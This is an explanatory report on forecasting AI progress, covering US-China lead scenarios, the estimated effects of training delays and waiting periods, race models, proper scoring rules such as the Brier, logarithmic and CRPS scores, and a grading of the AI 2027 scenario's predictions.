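Policies affect a forecast by changing these same inputs. Export controls slow the growth of a rival's computing power, and rules against distillation reduce copying. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, presents two scenarios that depend on such policies.

In the first scenario, the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and disrupts distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States doesn't act or loosens its controls, and Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones. Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario and no calculation behind the 12 to 24 months. It cites a study estimating that tighter controls would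 give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but doesn't estimate how many months of lead that advantage would produce.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because it competes with Chinese developers and wants the government to restrict their access to chips and to Anthropic's models. It also has an openly stated political aim of keeping democracies ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

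In the example above, A starts with a six-month lead. Halving copying would increase the lead to 8.6 months after two years, and ending it completely would increase the lead to 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range. For a 24-month lead, copying would have to end and B's own progress would have to fall from 9 points a year to 3. The lead could reach 18 months if copying ended and AI doubled the pace of A's research while B's stayed the same. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the upper half of Anthropic's range requires either very effective controls or strong feedback from AI research.

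Anthropic's argument therefore depends on why Chinese models are so close now. It attributes their position to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, along with talented researchers. If the first three explain most of it, closing off those workarounds would widen the lead, but the effect would be smaller if the researchers' own ideas explain more. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms also takes computing power, so a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress too. That is plausible and matches the assumption in the compute-slowdown model, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be by 2028.

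The scenarios would be hard to score even with probabilities attached, because Anthropic doesn't define how much enforcement would count as closing the loopholes. Partial enforcement is quite likely, and it would fit neither scenario as currently defined.

### What a short delay changes

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

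The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay sets a developer back by two to three days, which is 5% to 7% of the delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. After a pause, a developer might catch up to where it would have been anyway, or it might resume at its old pace and stay behind by the full length of the pause. The truth is presumably in between, and the AI Futures Project's estimate is very close to full catch-up. The main reason is probably that research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better algorithms.

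The measured lead could still shrink by much more than three days. If Anthropic had the best public model and released its successor six weeks late, a rival would have six more weeks to match the existing model, even if Anthropic's research had barely slowed.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made a rough estimate for a stricter policy that caps the share of computing power companies devote to making AI more capable. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its computing power for this research.

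| Policy | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
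| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | Rapid AI self-improvement | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period delays progress more than a single late training run does because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research later, so the next one arrives later too. But research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the total delay.

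The estimates by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. They are also medians of wide distributions. If the model overestimates how quickly a paused developer catches up, all the estimated delays from waiting periods and late training runs could be too short.

The AI Futures Project wants much longer delays than Amodei proposed. Its *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, and Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. A finding that small measures achieve little supports that case, so the project has an interest in it. This matters because the project is influential. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Gould and Bostock also argue that Amodei's proposals fall short, because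 they wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

In response to the objection that China would catch up if American companies slowed down, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The example supports this if copying is important. Suppose A's own progress falls from 12 points to 6 for one year and then recovers. A's lead disappears by the end of that year, but B then has less to copy, and the gap gradually returns to 6 points. Both developers end up 6 points behind where they would have been. If B never copied and its own research was as fast as A's, A's lead would disappear for good. So the more China copies, the stronger the case for both tighter distillation rules and slowing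 American developers, even though Anthropic and the AI Futures Project want different policies.

### What race models add

The simulations so far treat each developer's speed as given, but a developer can choose to go faster by taking less care. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use game theory to model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

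When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. The rival's expected payoff from winning is therefore at most *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can thus raise *s* as high as Δ/*e* without giving the rival a reason to cut its own safety further. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would reduce it to 40%.

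This supports Anthropic's view that a larger lead leaves more room for safety, but it also supports efforts to reduce enmity, which an openly declared contest between countries may increase. In the model, additional teams can make the race more dangerous, partly because the two best teams are then likely to be closer together. More surprisingly, better information about capabilities also raises the danger, since a team that knows its lead is narrow has a reason to take more risk. If real developers behave this way, accurate public measurements of a narrow lead would encourage them to take more risk.

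Race models give no dates because nothing in them is measured in years. The lead of 0.3 is a fraction of the progress a developer would give up to be fully safe, and the result is the same whether the race lasts two years or twenty. Some later models divide the race into rounds, but a forecaster would still need to know how long a round lasts. Race models can contribute to a dated forecast by linking its inputs. In the simulation above, for example, a forecaster could make both developers progress faster whenever the gap falls below 3 points, and estimate the size of that effect from how companies have behaved.

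The evidence on that behaviour is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, which argues for slowing down, notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. But OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security, and Anthropic then delayed its own, although both had close rivals.

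## Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Forecasters who know the formula can adjust their answers to improve their scores, so a good rule gives them no reason to report anything but what they believe. Lower is better for all the scores below except skill scores.

### Why some scores reward honesty

The obvious way to score a forecast, by the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, rewards exaggeration. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese developer will have the world's best model at the end of 2031. She expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 if she reports 30%, but only 0.30 if she reports 0%.

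The *Brier score* squares the distance. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when she reports what she believes. Reporting 30% now gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0% still gives 0.30. A rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

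The *logarithmic score* is −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper. Raising the reported probability slightly lowers the expected penalty at a rate of q/p and raises it at a rate of (1 − q)/(1 − p), and the two balance only when *p* equals *q*. The two scores differ most for events that a forecaster thought nearly impossible:

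| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

Some organisers cap the logarithmic score to avoid infinite penalties. The FluSight influenza forecasting challenge in the US capped the penalty at 10, which made the score improper, according to Bracher, Ray and colleagues in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021). Under that cap, giving an outcome a chance of 1 in 100,000 brings the same penalty as giving it no chance, so a forecaster can expect a better score by moving that probability to a likelier outcome.

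Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster gave more than 50% to the right answer, isn't strictly proper either, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise against using accuracy as a main measure.

### Scoring a quantity

Most questions about compute ask for an amount, and forecasters often answer with a few *quantiles*. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. The *pinball loss* for a quantile *q* at level τ, when the outcome is *y*, is

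- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the quantile
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

Raising the 90% quantile by one unit adds 0.1 to the penalty if the outcome is lower and subtracts 0.9 from it if the outcome is higher. The expected changes cancel when a lower outcome is nine times as likely as a higher one, which is the case when the quantile matches the forecaster's belief.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) covers the whole distribution:

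CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most *x*, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome *y* was at most *x* and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier score for the question "Will it be at most *x*?" over every possible *x*. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. If the forecaster gives a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome, so it has the same units as the forecast.

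The logarithmic score works for quantities too, with probability density in place of probability. It depends only on the density at the outcome, while the CRPS also depends on how far the rest of the forecast was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a count that turned out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first has the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gave 190 slightly more probability. The second does better on a close approximation to the CRPS, where lower is better, scoring 88.9 against 105.3 in their *Correction* (2022), because its probability was closer to 190 overall. Both scores are proper, but proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

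### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict the world's stock of AI computing power in five years, when the current stock is 20 million H100e. Ana's median is 500 million, which implies 1.9-fold growth a year, and Ben's is 2 billion, which implies 2.5-fold. Each gives a 90% range from a third of their median to three times their median. The actual stock after five years is 1.1 billion, or 2.2-fold growth a year.

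Assume that each forecast is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. Its standard deviation σ is then ln(3)/1.645 = 0.668. The outcome is *z* = ln(1,100/500)/0.668 = 1.18 standard deviations above Ana's median and 0.90 below Ben's, so *z* is −0.90 for Ben. The CRPS on the logarithmic scale is

σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below *z*, and φ(z) is the curve's height at *z*. On the raw scale, a formula from *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), a guide to scoring software, becomes

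y(2Φ(z) − 1) − 2m × exp(σ²/2) × [Φ(z − σ) + Φ(σ/√2) − 1],

where *m* is the forecaster's median.

| | Ana | Ben | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, raw scale | 367 million H100e | 604 million H100e | Ana |
| CRPS, logarithmic scale | 0.49 | 0.36 | Ben |

Ana's median was 600 million too low and Ben's was 900 million too high, so Ana wins on the raw scale. Ben wins on the logarithmic scale because his median was off by a factor of 1.8 and hers by a factor of 2.2. The logarithmic *score* doesn't require choosing between the scales, since the gap between two forecasters is the same on either. Ben wins on that score by 0.30, which means he gave the actual outcome about a third more probability density than Ana did.

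### Why the logarithmic scale usually fits better

Growth in computing power compounds, so a five-year forecast is mainly a forecast of the growth rate. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a quantity grows this way, a forecast's error on the logarithmic scale equals its error in the average growth rate times the length of the forecast.

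The raw scale penalizes overestimates of growth more than proportionally equal underestimates. Suppose the stock starts at 20 million and grows 2.24-fold a year. One forecaster expects 2-fold growth and another expects 2.5-fold, so their growth rates are wrong by almost the same proportion. After one year, the low forecast misses by 4.8 million and the high one by 5.2 million. After five years, the misses are about 488 million and 825 million. The low forecaster's advantage on the raw scale grows with the horizon. Honest reporting still has the best expected score, but no forecaster knows the true distribution, and the scale affects which mistakes are penalized more.

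Raw scores also let the largest quantities dominate an average. A 10% error about the United States would count for far more than a 50% error about Europe. Bosse and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations on both raw and logarithmic scales. The two scales mostly ranked the models in the same order on any single question, but the models' relative performance changed considerably when scores were averaged over many questions. The logarithmic scale penalized models more for missing an upswing and less for missing a downturn after a peak.

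The same property would matter for AI. A forecaster who kept predicting growth through a sudden collapse in chip sales could score fairly well on the logarithmic scale despite an enormous absolute error.

Scores on the logarithmic scale ignore absolute size. An error of a factor of two counts the same for a country with 1 million H100e as for one with 1 billion, but only the second error would leave power stations idle. A grid operator might reasonably prefer Ana's forecast to Ben's. Very small quantities can also have too much influence, because a fall in share from 0.2% to 0.1% counts as much as one from 40% to 20%. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both the natural and logarithmic scales. The organiser should choose the main scale before the outcome is known, and should convert the forecast and the outcome to logarithms before scoring. Taking the logarithm after computing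 the CRPS makes the score improper, and overconfident models did best under that score in Bosse and colleagues' simulation.

### Whether a forecast adds anything

A CRPS of 0.36 means little without something to compare it with. A *skill score* compares a forecast with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the baseline, and negative for a worse one. For computing power, the two natural baselines are no change and a continued trend. In the example above, the no-change baseline is a forecast of 20 million H100e. For the trend baseline, suppose the stock had recently grown 2.6-fold a year, which gives a median of 2.4 billion H100e, and assume the same relative spread as in Ana's and Ben's forecasts.

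| Skill on the logarithmic scale | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Against no change | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Against the continued trend | −0.03 | 0.25 |

Ana's forecast looks excellent compared with a forecast of no change, but extending the past trend as a straight line on a logarithmic chart would have done slightly better. Nearly any forecast of a fast-growing quantity will beat a forecast of no change, since the forecaster only has to predict that growth will continue.

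The skill scores of real forecasts also depend on the baseline. Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 missed Epoch's later estimate by 2 million H100e. A forecast of no change would have missed by 13.3 million, so Dean's skill against that baseline was 0.85. Extending the 3.3-fold trend also misses by 2 million, so Dean's skill against the trend was zero. The comparison with the trend is a little unfair to Dean, because the trend includes 2025 data, and a baseline should use only data that was available at the time of the forecast.

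A forecast of no change is a much tougher baseline for quantities that don't grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which people forecast, among other things, the percentage of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure was about 0.45% in 2024, the median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%. The median forecast's error was nearly eight times that of a no-change forecast, a skill of −6.9. A capability lead may behave more like this percentage than like computing power, because it has no strong reason to keep growing, so "the same lead as today" could be hard to beat.

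Even the no-change baseline can be ambiguous. The survey also asked about SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. The forecasters' skill was 0.73 if the baseline is 55%, the best score when the survey came out, but only 0.23 if it is the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 model reached soon afterwards.

Climate scientists report several baselines together. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for climate models, uses a forecast that repeats the monthly averages of 1985–2014 as its minimum standard. It also includes a simple model that scales regional changes in temperature and rainfall to the global average temperature. A complicated model that beats the averages but not the simple model has added little. Ecologists also compare forecasts with a baseline to find the *forecast skill horizon*, the point at which a forecast stops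 beating that baseline, as *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) explains. Scoring forecasts about AI separately for each year from one to five years ahead could show, for example, that a forecaster beats the trend for two years and then does no better than it.

Two details can distort skill scores. A baseline that gives only a single number is easier to beat than one that gives a sensible range around the same number, because it makes no allowance for uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline's score on each question also gives huge weight to questions the baseline got almost exactly right, so a few results like −6.9 would dominate the average. Forecasters could also gain by shifting their answers towards the baseline, which makes the skill score improper in theory, though Bosse and colleagues say most researchers consider this harmless in practice. Averaging the scores first and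 dividing once reduces the problem, and subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it removes the problem.

### Shares that add to 100%

If a forecaster puts the US share of computing power 4 points too high, the other shares must be 4 points too low in total. Adding up a separate score for each country therefore counts one mistake at least twice. Separate scores can also miss what the forecaster expects to happen together. In this invented example, each forecaster thinks two outcomes are equally likely:

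| | One possible outcome | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | US 70%, China 10%, others 20% | US 60%, China 20%, others 20% |
| Ben | US 70%, China 20%, others 10% | US 60%, China 10%, others 30% |

Suppose the outcome is 60% for the United States, 20% for China and 20% for others. Ana had given this combination a 50% chance, and Ben had not considered it. But both had given a 50% chance to a US share of 60% and a 50% chance to a Chinese share of 20%, so they get the same CRPS, 2.5 points for each country.

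The *energy score* extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. It is the average distance between the forecast's possible outcomes and the actual one, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. Distances are straight-line, with each share as a coordinate. Ana's energy score is 3.5 and Ben's is 8.0.

Another option is a joint logarithmic score, as used in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), a paper on forecasts that must add up to a total. When shares must add to exactly 100%, the scorer has to leave one out, because the others determine it. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the same whichever share the scorer drops. The energy score doesn't require dropping a share, but it treats a 5-point error the same for China as for the United States, even though 5 points could double China's share. If relative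 errors matter more, the organiser can ask for the ratio of China's computing power to America's and score its logarithm.

### Why twenty questions may be worth three

If two forecasters answer 20 questions about 2031, on topics such as Nvidia's output, Google's chips and the largest training run, a slump in AI investment would lower nearly all of the correct answers. Whoever had expected slower growth would then win on nearly all of the questions because of one lucky guess about investment.

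Let *r* be the average correlation, from question to question, of the gap between the two forecasters' scores. Then *n* questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones.

| Correlation | Value of 20 questions | Value of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.3, adding 980 questions of the same kind hardly helps. Questions about different causes or periods help much more. The formula also applies to forecasters who make the same mistakes. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models' forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.77, so together they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

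Telling skill from luck takes many questions, even when the questions are independent. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always off by 10 percentage points. If every event has a true probability of 50%, the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of getting the better score over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. If the questions had a correlation of 0.1, 100 of them would provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and the worse forecaster's chance of winning would be roughly 38%. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a public benchmark for AI forecasters, acknowledges that its statistical tests assume independent questions and may therefore overstate the confidence with which models can be ranked.

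When only first place counts, forecasters can also gain by gambling on correlated questions. Suppose the investment boom has a 60% chance of lasting, and 20 questions will all resolve as yes if it lasts and all as no if it doesn't. An honest forecaster answers 60% to everything and expects a Brier score of 0.24. A gambler who answers 100% to everything expects a much worse score, 0.40, but beats the honest forecaster 60% of the time. Paleka and colleagues warn that such a gambler may come first in a benchmark comparing many AI models, and they suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods.

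People do adjust their answers to win. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, was leading his department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 football World Cup. With a few games left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. He won by 0.002, about a tenth of the margin he thinks would have shown that he was the best forecaster.

Organisers can reduce the problem by asking for joint forecasts. In the boom example, a forecaster could give a 60% chance that all 20 questions resolve yes and a 40% chance that all 20 resolve no. If the boom lasts, the joint logarithmic score is −ln(0.6) = 0.51. Scoring each question separately at 60% and adding the scores would give 10.2, as if the 20 questions were independent. Where joint forecasts are impractical, the organiser can group questions by their common cause and average the scores within each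 group before comparing forecasters.

### A lead that can change sign

The US lead over China, in months, is negative when China is ahead. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the logarithmic scale won't work here.

The CRPS in plain months gives the same penalty to a forecast of 0 months when the outcome is −6 as to a forecast of 18 when the outcome is 12. Researchers often add a constant to data containing zeros so that they can take logarithms, but that would distort the scores for a lead. If an organiser added 24 months to every figure before taking logarithms, the first error would count almost twice as heavily as the second. For computing power or METR's time horizon, the organiser can score the logarithm of the ratio between the two countries, which is zero when they are level and negative when China leads.

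The CRPS doesn't measure whether a forecaster picked the right leader. Suppose one forecaster expects a US lead of 6 months and another expects a Chinese lead of 8 months, both with a standard deviation of 6 months, and China turns out to lead by 1 month. Both were off by 7 months, so they have the same CRPS. But the first gave China a 16% chance of leading, for a Brier score of 0.71, while the second gave it 91%, for a score of 0.01. A one-month lead is well within the uncertainty of any capability index, so the second forecaster's large advantage in Brier score may come from noise. Asking forecasters both who will lead and by how much makes such cases easy to spot.

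### "Who is first" questions

For a question about which company will lead, the organiser needs to list every possible answer, including "another company". If the question is who will reach some milestone first, the list also needs "nobody by the deadline". The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to the correct answer. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for every answer, which can produce odd results.

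MacKay illustrates this with a football match, and the same numbers work for AI companies. Suppose one forecaster gives Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of having the best model, and another gives them 55%, 45% and 0%. If Anthropic wins, the second forecaster, who gave it the higher chance, has the better logarithmic score (0.60 against 0.69, where lower is better). But the first has the better Brier score (0.38 against 0.41, where lower is also better), because splitting the remaining probability between two losers makes the sum of squared errors smaller. The logarithmic score seems fairer here, though the second forecaster's would be infinite if OpenAI won.

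Splitting one question into separate yes-or-no questions makes even uninformed forecasters look accurate. Paleka and colleagues use the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who knows nothing about them can give each a 1% chance and get an average Brier score of 0.0099. That is much better than the 0.25 for answering 50% on a coin toss, even though the forecast contains no information about who will win.

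### Calibration

The know-nothing forecaster is also perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Of the 100 events given a 1% chance, one happened. Paleka and colleagues contrast this with a forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five favourites won, which is twice the forecast rate, so this forecaster is less well calibrated but more useful.

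The Brier score gives credit for both qualities. If the scorer groups forecasts by the probability given, the average Brier score equals

f(1 − f) − resolution + miscalibration,

where *f* is the overall frequency of yes outcomes. *Resolution* is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and *f*, and miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and the forecast. With the cardinals, f(1 − f) is 0.0099. Backing the favourites earns 0.0019 for resolution and costs 0.0005 for miscalibration, for a total score of 0.0085.

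When forecasts about AI are poorly calibrated, their ranges are usually too narrow. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to answer about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Half of the questions called for a probability, and the rest for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. For example, readers gave a range for the percentage of human contestants that the best available AI system would beat in a programming contest.

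*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that readers' ranges for one question overlapped so little that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Any reader could have guaranteed success by answering 0 to 100. Comparing ranges in this way can reveal overconfidence before the answer is known, which is especially useful for forecasts that take years to resolve.

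One question would be limited evidence of overconfidence. If everyone's ranges were well calibrated, 10% would miss on average, but the misses could cluster on a few surprising questions, so that half or more of the readers missed on up to one question in five. Clustering can't explain Carlini's results, though, because he found overconfidence on all of the questions. His readers chose to take part, so the result may not apply to professional forecasters.

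Judging an individual reader takes longer. With 15 independent questions, a well-calibrated reader would miss four or more about 6% of the time, so three misses don't show that someone is poorly calibrated. Questions about AI in the same year are also correlated, so even four misses are weaker evidence than the 6% figure suggests.

Bracher and colleagues recommend the *interval score* for forecasts given as ranges. It adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, so forecasters can't score well by answering 0 to 100 every time, as they could if only misses counted. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. If the outcome is 85, a range of 0 to 100 scores 100, a range of 50 to 95 scores 45, and a range of 60 to 80 scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. Raising the top of a range by one point adds 1 to the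 width but cuts the penalty by 20 if the outcome is higher, so it improves the expected score only if the forecaster thinks the chance of a higher outcome is more than 5%.

A forecaster who learns that her 90% ranges contain the outcome only half the time can widen them. If her errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, her ranges should be about 2.4 times as wide on that scale. A five-year range like Ana's, which extends by a factor of 3 in each direction, would then extend by a factor of about 15.

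## Testing a forecast before its five years are over

Nobody can score a forecast about the end of 2031 until 2032, but governments and companies have to decide much sooner whether to rely on it. In the meantime they can compare its predictions for the first year or two with what happened, try the same method on past periods, check whether its probabilities fit together, or ask forecasters to predict each other's answers. None of these tests measures five-year accuracy directly.

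### Yearly checkpoints

A forecaster can give a figure for every year up to 2031, and an organiser can score each one when it comes due. How well an early error predicts the final error depends on the quantity being forecast.

Suppose a forecaster expects the world's stock of computing power to double every year, but it triples in the first. The forecast is already too low by a factor of 1.5. It will still be too low by a factor of 1.5 after five years if growth returns to the forecast rate, and by a factor of 7.6 if the stock keeps tripling. If errors are measured on a logarithmic scale and each year adds an independent error of similar size, the correlation between the first-year error and the five-year error is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the same error recurs every year, the correlation is 1. In both cases, checking the compute forecast after one year gives some information about how far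 off it will be after five.

By contrast, early errors in forecasting a capability lead may fade quickly. In the earlier example of two developers, the follower makes up half of the gap each year by copying, so the effect of a first-year surprise halves annually and only a sixteenth of it remains in the fifth year. If each year's surprise is independent, the correlation between the first-year and five-year errors is about 0.05. A forecaster could be badly wrong about the US-China lead in 2027 and still be right about it in 2031.

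### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, with what had happened since. Its method is to write down a detailed path, later check whether events are roughly following it, and estimate how fast they are moving along it. The estimate is given as a *pace multiplier*, where 1 means progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

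One prediction concerned the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 72% at the start, and the scenario had it reaching 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%. The simplest way to calculate the multiplier is to divide the actual gain by the predicted one:

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 = 0.19.

Progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted, but the period was only a few months, so one model release could change the figure a lot. If the predicted score of 85% was due four months after the start, extending the forecast in a straight line gives 98% after eight months. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, which means progress was 0.34 times as fast as predicted (a multiplier of 0.34).

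Other predictions did better, including one that was too cautious:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

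Overall, the project put the pace at roughly 65%, averaging within categories first so that each category counts equally. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on pace. If those seven averaged 90%, the other eight would average about 62%.

The project prefers the lower figure because most of its uncertainty is about how much capability a given amount of compute will produce. That makes sense for forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability, but the compute category alone is a better test of the scenario's compute forecasts. It is best to choose the weights before seeing the outcomes, because the choice changes the result here by up to 19 percentage points.

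Two of the grades also depend on what counts as the original forecast. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the project had published, which contained an error. The grade for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research, was only about 17%, mainly because the project had since lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. The rise from that lower starting point was close to what the project had expected.

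The project then used the 65% to recalculate the dates in the rest of the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Later in 2026, the project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. By the same simple arithmetic, the rapid phase would begin between March and October 2027. But the project had also changed its list of predictions, dropping old ones such as the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show how much progress sped up.

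The multipliers don't cover the race between developers, which the project graded in words. *AI 2027* overestimated how far ahead the leading American company would be. It forecast that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind in mid-2026. The later update measured a gap of about four months on the ECI, though the project suspects the true gap is larger.

### Why a pace multiplier is not a proper score

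A pace multiplier compares one predicted path with one outcome, so it does not reflect how confident the forecaster was. Errors can also cancel when multipliers are averaged. Multipliers of 0.2 and 1.8 average 1, the same as two perfect predictions.

Rewarding forecasters for multipliers close to 1 would also encourage them to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark score has a 70% chance of rising by 5 points and a 30% chance of rising by 20. If she predicts 5, the multiplier will be either 1 or 4, and its expected distance from 1 is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If she predicts 20, the multiplier will be either 0.25 or 1, and the expected distance is 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.53. She does best by predicting 20, even though she thinks 5 is more likely, because dividing by the forecast makes overestimates look smaller than underestimates.

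The 65% also measures the accuracy of the scenario rather than of its authors' forecasts. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, while Lifland's median at the time was 2030. And without a baseline, nobody can tell whether extending past trends would have done better. The multiplier is still useful for revising a detailed scenario, which is what the project designed it for. Ranking forecasters fairly would require probability distributions for each checkpoint and a proper scoring rule.

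### Hindcasts

A hindcast, such as Epoch AI's projection of 2024 from data up to 2019, produces five-year results immediately. Repeating the test from several start dates helps to show whether one good result was luck, but tests that overlap provide less evidence than the same number of separate ones. A data series from 2010 to 2025 allows 11 five-year hindcasts, one starting each year from 2010 to 2020, and at most three of them don't overlap.

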